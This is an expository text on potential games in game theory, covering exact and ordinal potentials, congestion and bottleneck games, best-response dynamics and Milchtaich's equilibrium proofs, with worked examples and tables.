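For each firm i, P equals i's profit multiplied by the quantities of all the other firms. Those quantities are positive and stay fixed when only firm i changes its quantity, so P rises exactly when i's profit does, whatever the shape of F.

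Two spring owners have no costs and sell at a price of 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each chooses a whole-number output of at least 1, and they start at 6 and 2.

| Outputs | Price | Profits | Product potential | Exact potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 4 | 24, 8 | 48 | 44 |
| 5, 2 | 5 | 25, 10 | 50 | 45 |
| 5, 3 | 4 | 20, 12 | 60 | 47 |

The first owner cuts output from 6 to 5 and gains 1. The product rises by 2, which is the gain times the other owner's output. The second owner then raises output from 2 to 3 and gains 2, and the product rises by 10, which is the gain times 5. The factor changes with the other owner's output, so the product isn't a weighted potential. Neither owner can gain by moving from the last row, so the process stops.

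The last column shows that this game also has an exact potential, 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂, which rises by 1 and then by 2. This potential depends on the price falling in a straight line. Yildiz notes that if firms can choose any quantity in an interval, an exact potential exists only when demand is linear. The product works for curved demand too, but only if quantities are positive. If the second owner could produce nothing, the product would be 0 whatever the first owner did, so it would not rise when the first owner's profit did.

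### A test for exact potentials

We can show that a game has an exact potential by constructing one. Monderer and Shapley found a convenient test that can also show that a game has none. A *closed path* is a sequence of one-player moves, not necessarily improvements, that ends where it began. A game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' gains, with losses counted as negative, sum to zero along every closed path. It is enough to check the closed paths of four moves in which two players each change strategy and then change back.

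If P is an exact potential, the mover's gain at each step equals the change in P, so the gains around any closed path add up to zero.

For the other direction, suppose that every closed path has sum zero. Fix any profile as a base, and let P(s) be the sum of the movers' gains along some path from the base to s. The choice of path doesn't matter, because going out along one path and back along another gives a closed path, whose sum is zero, so the two outward sums are equal. If a player moves from s to t, adding that move to a path to s gives a path to t, so P(t) − P(s) is the mover's gain.

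The four-move result extends to closed paths of any length. Suppose a path contains a move by player i followed directly by a move by player j. If j moved first, the path would follow the other two sides of the same square. The gains around the square sum to zero, so both routes give the same total, and swapping the two moves doesn't change the path's sum. Repeated swaps can sort any closed path so that all of player 1's moves come first, then all of player 2's, and so on. Only player 1 moves in the first block, so the gains there sum to player 1's payoff at the end of the block minus their payoff at the start. Because the path is closed, player 1 finishes on the strategy they started with, and that difference is zero. The same holds for every other block, so the whole path sums to zero.

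The Prisoner's Dilemma has only four profiles, so there is only one cycle of four moves to check. From mutual cooperation, the first suspect defects (+3), the second defects (+1), the first goes back to cooperating (−1), and the second does too (−3). The gains sum to 0, so the game has an exact potential. In Yildiz's version the gains are +1, +2, −1 and −1, which sum to 1, so no exact potential exists. In Matching Pennies, the four profitable moves form a cycle, and each gains 2, so the sum is 8.

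For two players, the four-move sum can be checked using the difference u₁ − u₂ in each cell of the payoff table. The sum for any rectangle of cells is zero exactly when the differences at the two pairs of opposite corners have equal totals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the differences are 0 and −9 in the top row and 9 and 0 in the bottom row, so both diagonals total 0. With ten strategies each, there are 2,025 rectangles, but checking the 81 that include the top left cell is enough, since the sums for all the others follow from them.

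No comparable shortcut exists for improvement cycles. Milchtaich's game with three resources has an improvement cycle of six moves but none of four, so searching its two-by-two parts would find nothing. The game still fails the exact test. An improvement cycle is a closed path with a positive sum, so some square must also have a non-zero sum. One such square consists of the profiles where each player uses resource 1 or 3, and its sum is 3 in one direction and −3 in the other.

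If strategies are numbers in an interval, such as quantities, the four-move test turns into a condition on derivatives. Shrinking the square to nothing gives

∂²uᵢ/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ

for every pair of players. The effect of j's strategy on i's incentive to move has to equal the effect of i's strategy on j's. Monderer and Shapley knew of no similar condition for ordinal potentials. Ewerhart found a partial one by looking for cycles close to an equilibrium. Suppose that near the equilibrium one firm's best response rises with the other's output, while the other's best response falls as the first firm's output rises. Draw a small rectangle round the equilibrium. When the second firm's output is high, the first firm gains by producing more, and when it's low, by producing less. The second firm's incentives run the opposite way. The firms can then chase each other round the four corners, just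 as Even and Odd do in Matching Pennies, and the game has no potential of any kind. So in a game with a generalized ordinal potential, the best responses of any two players near a well-behaved interior equilibrium must not slope in opposite directions.

### Every exact potential game is a congestion game

Monderer and Shapley also showed that every finite game with an exact potential can be written as a congestion game with the same players, strategies and payoffs.

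To see why, subtract P from player i's payoff. When i moves, both change by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. It can therefore depend only on what the others do, and the payoff splits into two parts:

uᵢ(s) = P(s) + dᵢ(s₋ᵢ).

The first part is common to all the players, and player i has no influence over the second. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, P is 0 if both suspects cooperate, 3 if one defects and 4 if both defect. The second part of a suspect's payoff is +6 if the other cooperates and −3 if the other defects. When one suspect defects, the second part of the other's payoff drops by 9, but the defector's own payoff doesn't include this loss. P can therefore rise with every move while both players end up worse off.

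The two parts then have to come from resources. For convenience, let resources pay their users instead of charging them.

- For each profile t, set up a resource that a player uses whenever they play their own part in t. It pays P(t) to each user if all the players use it, and nothing otherwise. In profile s, only the resource for s itself has every player on it, so every player receives P(s).
- For each player i and each combination x of the other players' strategies, set up a resource that i always uses. Any other player uses it *unless* they are playing their part in x. It pays dᵢ(x) if it has a single user and nothing otherwise. Player i is alone on it exactly when the others play x, and so receives dᵢ(x).

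The Prisoner's Dilemma needs eight such resources, four of each sort. If the first suspect cooperates and the second defects, both use the resource for that profile, which gives them 3 each. The first suspect alone uses the resource for "the second defects" and gets −3, for a total of 0. The second suspect alone uses the resource for "the first cooperates" and gets 6, for a total of 9. These totals match the payoffs in the original table.

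The construction starts from P, so it doesn't help find a potential, and it uses more resources than there are profiles. Its value is theoretical, since it shows that every exact potential for a finite game, not only those for traffic games, can be written as a Rosenthal sum.

### Players whose type matters

In many settings, people care about who else has made the same choice, not just how many. *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues, 2026) gives a potential for a family of such games. One is the Bakers and Millers Game, where each baker wants to be at a location with many millers per baker, and each miller wants many bakers per miller.

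Suppose location V has 5 bakers and 7 millers, and location W has 3 of each. A baker at W has one miller per baker. Moving to V would raise this to 7/6, so the baker gains by moving. A miller at V has 5/7 of a baker per miller and would get 3/4 by moving to W.

The potential is the product, over all locations, of the number of ways to arrange the people there in a row when people of the same trade are indistinguishable. At V there are 792 ways to place 5 bakers among 12 people, and at W there are 20 ways to place 3 among 6, so the potential is 792 × 20 = 15,840. Either improvement raises it, to 1,716 × 10 = 17,160 if the baker moves from W to V, or to 462 × 35 = 16,170 if the miller moves from V to W instead.

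Alimi and colleagues take the logarithm of this product as their potential and prove that when a player with utility u moves, the potential changes by exactly as much as log(1 + u). In the example, the baker's 1 + u goes from 2 to 13/6, a factor of 13/12, and the product grows by the same factor, from 15,840 to 17,160. The calculation resembles Rosenthal's. A move changes the terms for only two locations, and nearly all the factorials cancel, leaving the ratio of people to own-type people at the new location and at the old one.

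The logarithm is an increasing function, so replacing each player's utility u with log(1 + u) changes none of the improvement moves. This replacement also makes the potential exact, so the game is a congestion game in another form, although the players' types matter in it. Similarly, as long as profits are positive, the logarithm of Cournot's product is an exact potential for the game in which each firm's payoff is the logarithm of its profit.

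The result also settled open questions. Krogmann and colleagues had proved that equilibria exist when each baker may use only certain locations and millers may go anywhere, but their proof was complicated, and they did not know whether a potential existed. The new potential still works when both bakers and millers are restricted, because limiting a player's options only removes moves. It also gives a polynomial upper bound on the number of improvement moves in terms of the number of players.

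### Ties

Ordinal and generalized ordinal potentials are the same if no player is ever indifferent between two of their own strategies when the others' choices are fixed. Every one-player move is then either a gain or the reverse of a gain, so a function that rises with every gain also falls with every loss. With ties, even a two-by-two game can have a generalized ordinal potential but no ordinal potential.

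| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From (Top, Left), the row player gains by switching to Bottom. The column player then gains by switching to Right, and the row player then gains by switching back to Top. Play stops at (Top, Right), where the column player gets 0 from either column. These three are the only improvement moves in the game, and they don't form a cycle. Numbering the profiles 0, 1, 2, 3 in the order visited gives a generalized ordinal potential.

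The game has no ordinal potential. An ordinal potential would have to rise three times between (Top, Left) and (Top, Right). But it can rise only if the player who moves gains, and the column player is indifferent between those two profiles, so it must have the same value at both.

Voorneveld and Norde (1996) showed in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games* that a finite game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no *weak improvement cycle*, which is a closed path on which no mover loses and at least one gains. In the game above, the movers gain 1, 1, 2 and 0 along the path through all four profiles and back to (Top, Left). This path is a weak improvement cycle, so the game has no ordinal potential.

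A game with an ordinal potential has no weak improvement cycle, because the potential would never fall along the cycle and would rise at least once, so it couldn't return to its starting value. Conversely, suppose a finite game has no such cycle. Two profiles belong to the same group if each can be reached from the other by moves that don't lower the mover's payoff. Every move within a group is a tie, because a gain could be completed to a weak improvement cycle. Play that leaves a group by moves without losses can't return to it, or the two groups would have been one. Each group therefore has a longest chain of further groups that can be reached from it, and P can be minus the length of that chain. A tie keeps play within the group and leaves P unchanged, while a gain leads to a group with a shorter chain, so P rises.

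Voorneveld and Norde's theorem also holds for games with infinitely many profiles if the profiles can be listed in a sequence. For larger sets of profiles, it needs an additional condition on their order, since the order may have too many levels to represent with real numbers. Norde and Patrone, in *A potential approach for ordinal games*, drop that condition by ranking the profiles without assigning them numbers, much as Kukushkin does for best responses.

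The difference between ordinal and generalized ordinal potentials matters to anyone who uses a potential to locate equilibria. Yildiz notes that a game with an ordinal potential P has exactly the same equilibria as the game in which every player's payoff is P. If P is only a generalized ordinal potential, a profile where no single player can raise P is still an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria where a player can raise P. For example, if every payoff in a game is zero, nobody can ever gain, so every profile is an equilibrium and any function is a generalized ordinal potential. Such a function may reach its maximum at a single arbitrary profile. An ordinal potential for this game has to be constant, so every profile maximizes it.

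According to Biggar and Shames, a game has an ordinal potential if and only if its preference graph is acyclic. This is true for games without ties, which make up most of their examples, but it can fail for games with ties, however the graph is drawn. They draw a tie as two opposite arrows, which form a cycle, so the game with all payoffs zero has a cyclic graph even though a constant function is an ordinal potential for it. If arrows mark only strict gains, the two-by-two game above has an acyclic graph but no ordinal potential.

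## What other ways are there to show that no cycle exists?

Rosenthal's function does not rule out cycles when players differ or care only about the worst resource they use. In these cases, one can examine what a cycle would have to contain, use a list of numbers instead of a single one, or find a potential that rises with every best response but not necessarily with every improving move.

### The worst payoff on a cycle

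Milchtaich proves by contradiction, without using a potential, that a game has no improvement cycle if each player uses one resource, all users of a resource get the same payoff, and that payoff never rises when another player joins.

1. During the cycle, the number of users changes at some resources. These include every resource that a player joins or leaves.
2. Look at all the payoffs that users of these resources get at any moment of the cycle, and take the lowest. Say resource A pays it. Since extra users never raise a payoff, A also pays this amount when it has the most users.
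3. The number of users at A changes, so at some move a newcomer brings it up to its highest value. This newcomer gets the lowest payoff.
4. The newcomer came from another resource in the same collection, which paid at least the lowest payoff. The move was therefore not an improvement, which contradicts the assumption.

Rosenthal's function also covers this game, but it fails if a lorry counts as two cars, whereas the argument by contradiction still works. Suppose a resource's payoff depends on exactly who uses it and never rises when somebody joins. Start from a moment when A has the lowest payoff and go back through the cycle. If the last change at A was a departure, A had more users before it and its payoff was no higher, so A had the lowest payoff then too. The changes at A can't all be departures, because the cycle returns to its starting point, so going back eventually leads to an arrival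 after which A had the lowest payoff. Step 4 then applies as before.

Milchtaich's other proof covers games in which players may value the same resource differently but have only two strategies. There are n players, and each player's payoff from a strategy never rises with the number using it. Suppose there is an improvement cycle, and let m be the highest number of players on strategy 2 during it. Some player i brings the number up to m by switching from strategy 1. Player i therefore prefers being one of m players on strategy 2 to being one of n − m + 1 on strategy 1.

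From then on, strategy 2 never has more than m players, so i's payoff there never falls below what it was on arrival. Strategy 1 always has at least n − m players, so if i went back it would have at least n − m + 1, and i would get no more than they did just before leaving. Player i therefore never gains by going back. But the cycle has to return i to strategy 1, so no such cycle exists.

The proof compares player i's payoffs only with each other, so how much the other players value either strategy doesn't matter. Milchtaich's motivating example is an experiment by Milinsky, who fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank. On average the fish divided in proportion to the food supply. If one end supplied twice as much food as the other, four fish would feed there and two at the other end, and none could eat more by crossing. By Milchtaich's theorem, if fish cross one at a time, and only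 when they gain by it, they must eventually stop, even if some prefer the food at one end. With a third feeding place the proof fails, because player i could leave 2 for 3 and later go from 3 to 1, and Milchtaich's two players with three resources can cycle.

### Sorting the costs

In a computer network, the slowest link on a route usually limits the whole connection. *Bottleneck congestion games* model this by making a player's cost the highest cost among the resources they use, instead of the sum. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2012) study these games in *Strong equilibria in games with the lexicographical improvement property*, assuming that a resource's cost never falls when more players use it.

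Suppose three players send data over four links with these costs:

| Link | One user | Two users |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | – |
| b | 1 | 6 |
| c | 1 | 8 |
| d | 5 | 7 |

Player 1 uses either a alone or both b and c. Player 2 uses b or d, and player 3 uses c or d.

| Links of players 1, 2 and 3 | Their costs | Costs sorted from worst to best | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a; b; c | 9, 1, 1 | 9, 1, 1 | 11 |
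| b and c; b; c | 8, 6, 8 | 8, 8, 6 | 22 |
| b and c; d; c | 8, 5, 8 | 8, 8, 5 | 21 |
| b and c; d; d | 1, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 1 | 15 |
| b and c; b; d | 6, 6, 5 | 6, 6, 5 | 17 |

Player 1's first move lowers their own cost by 1 and raises the other two players' combined cost by 12. The total cost doubles, and Rosenthal's function rises from 11 to 16. But the list of costs, sorted from highest to lowest, falls in dictionary order at every move. Dictionary order compares two lists at the first place where they differ, so 8, 8, 6 is lower than 9, 1, 1 because 8 is lower than 9.

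This happens in every bottleneck congestion game. Suppose player i's cost falls from p to q.

1. Another player's cost can rise only if i has joined a resource they use and that resource now sets their cost. Player i uses it too, and pays q for the worst of their own resources. The other player's new cost is therefore at most q, which is less than p.
2. So nobody whose cost was already p or more pays more than before.
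3. Nobody whose cost was below p now pays p or more.
4. Player i used to pay p and now pays less.

The list has therefore lost one entry of p or more and gained none, and no other such entry has risen. The new list is lower in dictionary order, so the game has no improvement cycle.

Harks and colleagues also turn such a list into a single number by raising each entry to a high power M and adding the results. If M is large enough, one 9 outweighs any number of 8s that the game can produce. If two lists of k entries first differ where one has u and the other a smaller number v, M is large enough for that comparison when it exceeds log k / (log u − log v). In a finite game, a single M can exceed this bound for every comparison. The bound is a little over 9.3 for player 1's first move, but M = 7 is enough for every improvement in the game. At that first move, the sum of seventh powers falls from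 4,782,971 to 4,474,240, but the sum of sixth powers rises.

One can also sort the terms of Rosenthal's function instead of the players' costs, as *Strong equilibrium in games with common and complementary local utilities* (Kukushkin, 2014) does. In the example, the terms are 9, 1, 1 at the start and 8, 6, 1, 1 after the first move. A move changes only the terms for the links the player leaves or joins. Apart from the unchanged terms that don't belong to the mover, the list consists of the mover's own costs, one for each link they use. The highest of these falls from p to q, so the list falls. (A list that runs out first counts as the lower one.) This version also works if sharing lowers the cost of some resources, provided that the cost depends only on the number of users.

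### When groups move together

The list of players' costs also rules out cycles of group moves, in which several players switch at once and each of them gains. Let p be the highest cost that any member of the group had before the move. Every member's cost is below p after the move, because it is lower than that member's old cost. If an outsider's cost rises, some member has joined a resource that the outsider uses, and that member's new cost is at least as high as the outsider's, so the outsider's new cost is also below p. The list therefore falls as before, and every sequence of group improvements ends at a strong equilibrium, where no group can move in a way that benefits all its members.

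Harks and colleagues say that a finite game has the *lexicographical improvement property* if each profile can be given a fixed-length list of non-negative numbers such that every profitable group move lowers the sorted list lexicographically. They prove that this is equivalent to giving each profile a single number that every such move lowers. By the group version of Apt and colleagues' equivalence theorem, it is also equivalent to having no group cycles. Such lists therefore exist for the same finite games as numerical potentials, but they can be much easier to find.

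If each player uses only one resource, taking the worst resource and taking the sum give the same result. Kukushkin describes an early example from Moulin, in which pirates sail for a treasure island on either of two ships, and each ship is slower the more pirates are aboard. Milchtaich's first proof shows that no cycle exists when pirates change ships one at a time, and the sorted list shows the same when they change in groups.

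Each bottleneck game has a profile with the lowest list of costs, which is a strong equilibrium. This profile also minimizes the highest cost among the players, and nobody's cost could fall without somebody else's rising. Other strong equilibria may be worse. Harks and colleagues describe a network where two players share a starting point and a destination and can choose among three paths. In one strong equilibrium their costs are 0 and 1, and in another they are both 1. The second is still a strong equilibrium because no joint move would lower both players' costs.

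The guarantee fails if each player's cost is the sum of their resource costs instead of the largest one. The following game comes from a construction in Kukushkin's paper. Resource a costs 0 for one user and 6 each for two, b costs 4 for one and 5 each for two, and c and d each cost 1 for one and 4 each for two. Player 1 uses a and c, or b and d. Player 2 uses a and d, or b and c.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Costs if players add | Costs if only the worst counts |
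|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | a, d | 7, 7 | 6, 6 |
| a, c | b, c | 4, 8 | 4, 4 |
| b, d | a, d | 8, 4 | 4, 4 |
| b, d | b, c | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |

If each player's cost is the sum of the costs of their resources, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so group moves can cycle and there is no strong equilibrium. If each player's cost is only that of their worst resource, the two profiles where one player chooses a and the other chooses b are both strong equilibria.

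Suppose players combine the costs of several resources by a continuous rule under which their cost rises if the cost of every resource does. Kukushkin proves that, when crowding always hurts, only a rule that depends on the worst resource alone guarantees an equilibrium from which the players cannot all gain by changing their choices together.

The guarantee of a strong equilibrium also depends on costs not falling as more players use a resource. In another of Kukushkin's examples, restated in costs, resources a and b each cost 2 for one user and 0 for two, while c costs 3 for one user and 1 for two. Player 1 uses either all three resources or only a, and player 2 uses either all three or only b. Each player's cost is that of the worst resource they use. If both use all three, each has cost 1. If one player then switches to a single resource, that player's cost falls to 0 and the other's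 rises to 3. If both switch, each has cost 2, and neither can gain by changing alone. The sorted Rosenthal terms still rule out cycles of improvements by single players, but the game has no strong equilibrium because both players would gain by returning to all three resources together.

### A potential for best responses only

Some games have improvement cycles but no best-response cycles. A potential for such a game needs to rise only when a player switches to a best response.

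Suppose several firms decide whether to enter a market. Firm i prefers to be in if at most tᵢ others are in, and prefers to be out otherwise, where tᵢ is a whole number. Let xᵢ be 1 if firm i is in and 0 if it is out, and set

P = Σᵢ xᵢ(tᵢ + ½) − (number of pairs of firms that are both in).

If m other firms are in, firm i's entry adds tᵢ + ½ and creates m new pairs, so P changes by tᵢ + ½ − m. This is positive exactly when m is at most tᵢ, which is when the firm wants to enter. If firm i leaves, P changes by m − tᵢ − ½, which is positive exactly when m is more than tᵢ. The ½ keeps the change from being zero when m equals tᵢ. P therefore rises by at least ½ with every best response.

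Let firms A, B, C and D have limits 0, 1, 1 and 3, and start with an empty market.

| Move | Firms now in | P |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | 0 |
| A enters | A | 0.5 |
| B enters | A, B | 1 |
| D enters | A, B, D | 2.5 |
| A leaves | B, D | 4 |

Firm A enters and leaves within four moves, yet P only increases. The process stops with B and D in the market, because C would face two other firms if it entered and tolerates only one. Milchtaich's two-strategy proof also rules out a cycle here, but it doesn't provide a function like P.

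The same idea works if firms choose how many units to produce and care only about the total that the others produce. Suppose each firm always has a single best response, which never rises when the others' total does. We can treat each unit as a separate entry decision. Let Tᵢ(u) be the highest total of the others at which firm i's best response is still at least u units, or −1 if there is none. Then take

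P = Σᵢ [(Tᵢ(1) + ½) + … + (Tᵢ(xᵢ) + ½)] − Σ xᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of firms. If the others produce S in total, a u-th unit from firm i changes P by Tᵢ(u) + ½ − S. When the firm raises its output to its best response, every unit it adds is one it wants at S, so Tᵢ(u) is at least S and each added unit raises P. When it cuts output to its best response, every unit it drops is one it doesn't want at S, so Tᵢ(u) is below S and each dropped unit raises P too.

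For example, suppose a firm's best response is 3 units if the others produce 0 or 1, 2 units if they produce 2 or 3, 1 unit if they produce 4 to 6, and 0 units if they produce more. Its values of T are 6, 3 and 1. If the others produce 3 and the firm cuts back from 3 units to 2, P rises by 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Stopping production may also be better for the firm than making 3 units, but it would lower P by 2.5. The potential therefore rules out only best-response cycles.

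Improvement cycles can occur in such games. Suppose Even and Odd play Matching Pennies, but each can also walk away with 5 pennies whatever the other does. The choices are numbered 0 for walking away, 1 for heads and 2 for tails. Each player's best response is always 0, so it never rises with the other's number, and best-response play ends within two moves. But players who accept smaller gains can keep switching between heads and tails forever, so no function rises with every improvement.

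### Games in which only a total matters

Kukushkin (2004) proves a general theorem for such games in *Best response dynamics in finite games with additive aggregation*. If strategies in a finite game are numbers, each player is affected only by the sum of the others' choices, and one of three "single crossing" conditions holds, then every best-response path leads to an equilibrium.

Single crossing conditions make a player's best responses move in one direction as the total changes. In the strict form, if a player finds a larger choice at least as good as a smaller one at some total, the player strictly prefers the larger choice at any higher total. Best responses then rise with the total, and economists call the choices *strategic complements*. If the player instead strictly prefers the larger choice at any lower total, best responses fall as the total rises, as in the market-entry game,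 and the choices are *strategic substitutes*.

For games with complements, Tarski's fixed-point theorem for increasing functions already implied that an equilibrium exists. That theorem has no counterpart for decreasing functions, and games with substitutes can lack an equilibrium. Novshek found in 1985 that they have one if only the sum of the others' choices matters to each player. Kukushkin later doubted that Novshek's text contained a real proof and published a rigorous argument in 1994. The 2004 theorem adds that best-response play reaches an equilibrium from any starting point, which neither Tarski's theorem nor Novshek's result implies.

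Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk, in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*, adapted a device that Huang had invented for another purpose in 2002. They used it to show that games with either complements or substitutes have a "pseudo-potential" if players respond to a suitable aggregate of the others' choices, such as the sum. Their results cover a Cournot market in which firms can produce only whole units. The product potential for Cournot's market required every firm to have the same cost per unit, but here costs may differ as long as each firm's best output moves in one direction as the others produce more.

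Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, explains why complements and substitutes behave so alike. Suppose player i's best response rises with a weighted sum of the others' choices, in which player j's choice has weight aᵢⱼ. The key condition is that the weights are symmetric, so that aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ for every pair, though they may be positive for some pairs and negative for others. The potential then contains the term aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ for each pair. In the market-entry game, where every weight is −1, these terms sum to minus the number of pairs of entrants.

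One of Kukushkin's examples concerns the owners of neighbouring car parks, who decide how brightly to light them. Light from next door lowers an owner's insurance costs, which makes the owner's own lamps less worthwhile. The weights are mutual because this effect depends mainly on the distance between the car parks, which is the same in both directions. Without mutual weights, best responses can cycle, as they do in Matching Pennies. If we number heads 0 and tails 1, Even wants to raise their number when Odd does, but Odd wants to lower theirs when Even raises theirs, so the weights are +1 and −1.

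Jensen (2010) extended the method to many aggregates that aren't sums. It requires a single function of everybody's choices that can be written, for each player, as the sum of two parts: one that depends on the player's own choice and the aggregate they respond to, and one that depends only on the others' choices. The first part must also grow faster with the aggregate when the player's own choice is larger. In the market-entry game, minus the number of pairs of entrants meets this condition. For firm i, it equals xᵢ times minus the number of others who are in, less the number of pairs among those others.

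In finite games this is enough to rule out best-response cycles when best responses rise with the aggregate. For infinite games, Jensen also assumed that best responses don't jump in certain ways. *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses* (Kukushkin, 2015) removed that assumption. An explicit potential is most useful in infinite games. In *Cournot tatonnement and potentials*, Kukushkin notes that an argument by contradiction can rule out best-response cycles, and cites the 2004 theorem as an example. But convergence in infinite games requires a potential that behaves well at limits, and he finds it hard to imagine proving that one exists without writing it down.

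Jensen's condition doesn't cover every aggregate that works. Kukushkin (2015) points out that best responses also can't cycle if each player responds to the smallest of the others' choices, or to the largest. But the aggregate generally has to be a single number. In one of his examples, three players each decide whether to supply a good of their own, and each responds to the list of quantities of all three goods that the others supply. Player 1 supplies only if player 2 does not, player 2 only if player 3 does not, and player 3 only if player 1 does not. In a pure equilibrium, players 1 and 3 would both do the opposite of player 2, and so the same as each other, but player 3 must also do the opposite of player 1. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, although each player's best response falls as the others supply more.

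## Can an equilibrium be proved to exist when some improvement paths cycle?

An equilibrium can be proved to exist even when some improvement paths cycle. The standard examples are Milchtaich's congestion games with personal payoffs, in which each player picks one place and crowding never helps, but how much it hurts may differ from player to player. Best responses can cycle in these games, so Rosenthal's method does not work in general. Milchtaich instead proves that every such game has an equilibrium by adding the players one at a time.

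### A cycle of best responses

Milchtaich's example has three players and three places. Player i gets −10 at place i, however many others are there. At any other place j, with n people there including player i, the payoff is

((j − i) mod 3) × (1/n − 2/3),

where "mod 3" takes the remainder on division by 3, so the first factor is 1 or 2. Multiplying every payoff by 6 gets rid of the fractions without changing anybody's preferences. Each cell below gives a player's payoff alone at a place and then with one other person.

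| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | −60, −60 | 2, −1 | 4, −2 |
| **Player 2** | 4, −2 | −60, −60 | 2, −1 |
| **Player 3** | 2, −1 | 4, −2 | −60, −60 |

Every player has a first choice, worth 4 if unshared, and a second choice, worth 2 if unshared. Sharing lowers the payoff by 6 at the first choice and by 3 at the second, so a player who has to share would rather share the second choice.

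Suppose player 1 is at place 2 and the others are both at place 1, which is the profile (2, 1, 1). The following six moves lead back to it.

| Profile | Move | Mover's payoff | Gain | Another player who could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | Player 1 goes to 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 | Player 2, by 4, going to 3 |
| (3, 1, 1) | Player 2 goes to 3 | −2 to −1 | 1 | Player 3, by 5, going to 2 |
| (3, 3, 1) | Player 3 goes to 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 | Player 1, by 4, going to 2 |
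| (3, 3, 2) | Player 1 goes to 2 | −2 to −1 | 1 | Player 2, by 5, going to 1 |
| (2, 3, 2) | Player 2 goes to 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 | Player 3, by 4, going to 1 |
| (2, 1, 2) | Player 3 goes to 1 | −2 to −1 | 1 | Player 1, by 5, going to 3 |

In Milchtaich's original units, the gains alternate between 1/3 and 1/6. The cycle rules out a generalized ordinal potential. Each move is also a best response, because the mover's only other option has a payoff of −60, so no function increases with every best-response move either.

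The game nevertheless has two equilibria. In (3, 1, 2), each player has their first choice alone. In (2, 3, 1), each player has their second choice alone, and any player who switched to their first choice would have to share it and would get −2 instead of 2.

The last column of the table shows that each of the six profiles in the cycle is one move away from one of these equilibria. At each profile a second player could also gain, and that player's move would lead directly to (2, 3, 1) from the first, third and fifth rows and to (3, 1, 2) from the others. In these units the second player always has more to gain than the one who moves, so the cycle continues only as long as the player with less to gain moves first each time.

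### Why two players cannot do this

With two players, improvement moves can cycle in these games but best responses cannot. Each move in a cycle raises the mover's payoff, and no player's payoff can rise forever, so some player's payoff must fall at some point. That happens only when the other player moves to the place that player already occupies.

1. A has just played a best response, so only B can gain by moving next.
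2. If B does move, B leaves p for a best response elsewhere.
3. A is now alone at p, which is at least as good for A as sharing it. No other place is emptier than it was when A chose p. So p is still a best response for A, and play has reached an equilibrium.

Step 3 fails if A moved to a better resource but not the best one, as player 1 does in the first move of the earlier two-player cycle. When player 2 leaves, player 1 moves to the best resource, and the cycle continues.

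Step 1 fails with three players. When player 2 joins player 1 at place 3 in the table above, the next to move is player 3, who is not affected by the crowding there. Milchtaich adds that in any three-player game without ties, an endless best-response path eventually repeats a six-profile cycle of this form.

### Which differences in taste cause the trouble

A game with personal payoffs can still have a potential. Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, study games where each player chooses between two places, and the pair may differ from player to player. They draw each place as a point and each player as a line joining that player's two places. If the lines form a tree, meaning they connect all the places without closing a loop, best responses cannot cycle.

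The reason is that one set of payoffs, common to all players, can then reproduce every player's ranking. To construct these payoffs, we build up the tree one player at a time. Each new player brings one new place, whose payoffs we can choose to fit that player's ranking, stretching the existing payoffs if necessary to leave room between them. The result is an ordinary congestion game, so Rosenthal's function applies.

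Each of Milchtaich's three players would consider only two places, so drawing a line between each player's two places gives a triangle. The third player's line joins two places that already have their payoffs. For a person alone, common payoffs would have to make place 3 better than place 2 to suit player 1, place 1 better than place 3 to suit player 2, and place 2 better than place 1 to suit player 3. No three numbers satisfy all of these conditions.

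Ackermann and Röglin also find that when the places and players form a single ring, only one kind of ranking allows best responses to cycle. From best to worst, it is the first choice alone, the second choice alone, the second choice shared, and the first choice shared. All three of Milchtaich's players have this kind of ranking.

Another harmless difference between players is a personal constant for each place. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* (Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues, 2007) studies games in which each place has one delay function for everybody, and each player combines it with their own constant, for example by adding or multiplying. If each player uses one place and all players add equally to the congestion, the game has a generalized ordinal potential. The additive case works like the game of the two bridges, where the extra minute to reach the far bridge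 was a resource with a single user. If the delays and constants are positive, taking logarithms reduces the multiplicative case to the additive one.

Milchtaich's cycle also uses a common function, 1/n − 2/3, multiplied by a personal constant of 1 or 2. But this function is positive for one person and negative for two, so a larger constant makes a place better for someone alone there and worse for someone sharing it. We also can't take the function's logarithm, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

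### Adding the players one at a time

The proof that every game in Milchtaich's family has an equilibrium is by induction on the number of players. A game with one player has an equilibrium because that player can take the best place. The inductive step assumes that every game in the family with n − 1 players has an equilibrium and considers a game with n players.

We remove one player. The others play a game of the same kind, so by induction they have an equilibrium. Each place's base number is the number of players there in this equilibrium. We then put the missing player back at a place that is a best response. That place is now *overfull*, with one player above its base number, and all the other places are at their base numbers.

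Only people at the overfull place can have a reason to move, because nobody else's payoff has changed and no alternative has become emptier. If one of them can gain by moving, they switch to a best response. The place they leave returns to its base number and the place they join becomes overfull, so exactly one place is overfull at every stage. Somebody there may now want to leave, and the process repeats.

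Milchtaich's lemma is that nobody in this chain moves twice. Suppose player i arrives at place p.

1. On i's arrival, p has one person above its base number and every other place is at its base number. Since i chose a best response, i's payoff at p is at least what i would get by bringing any other place to one above its base.
2. From then on p is either at its base number or one above it, so i's payoff there never falls below its value on arrival.
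3. Every other place always has at least its base number of people. If i joined one, it would have at least one more than that, and i would get no more than i turned down on arrival.
4. So i never again gains by moving.

The same reasoning shows that the player who was put back never moves again after entering. At most n − 1 other players can be displaced, so the chain stops.

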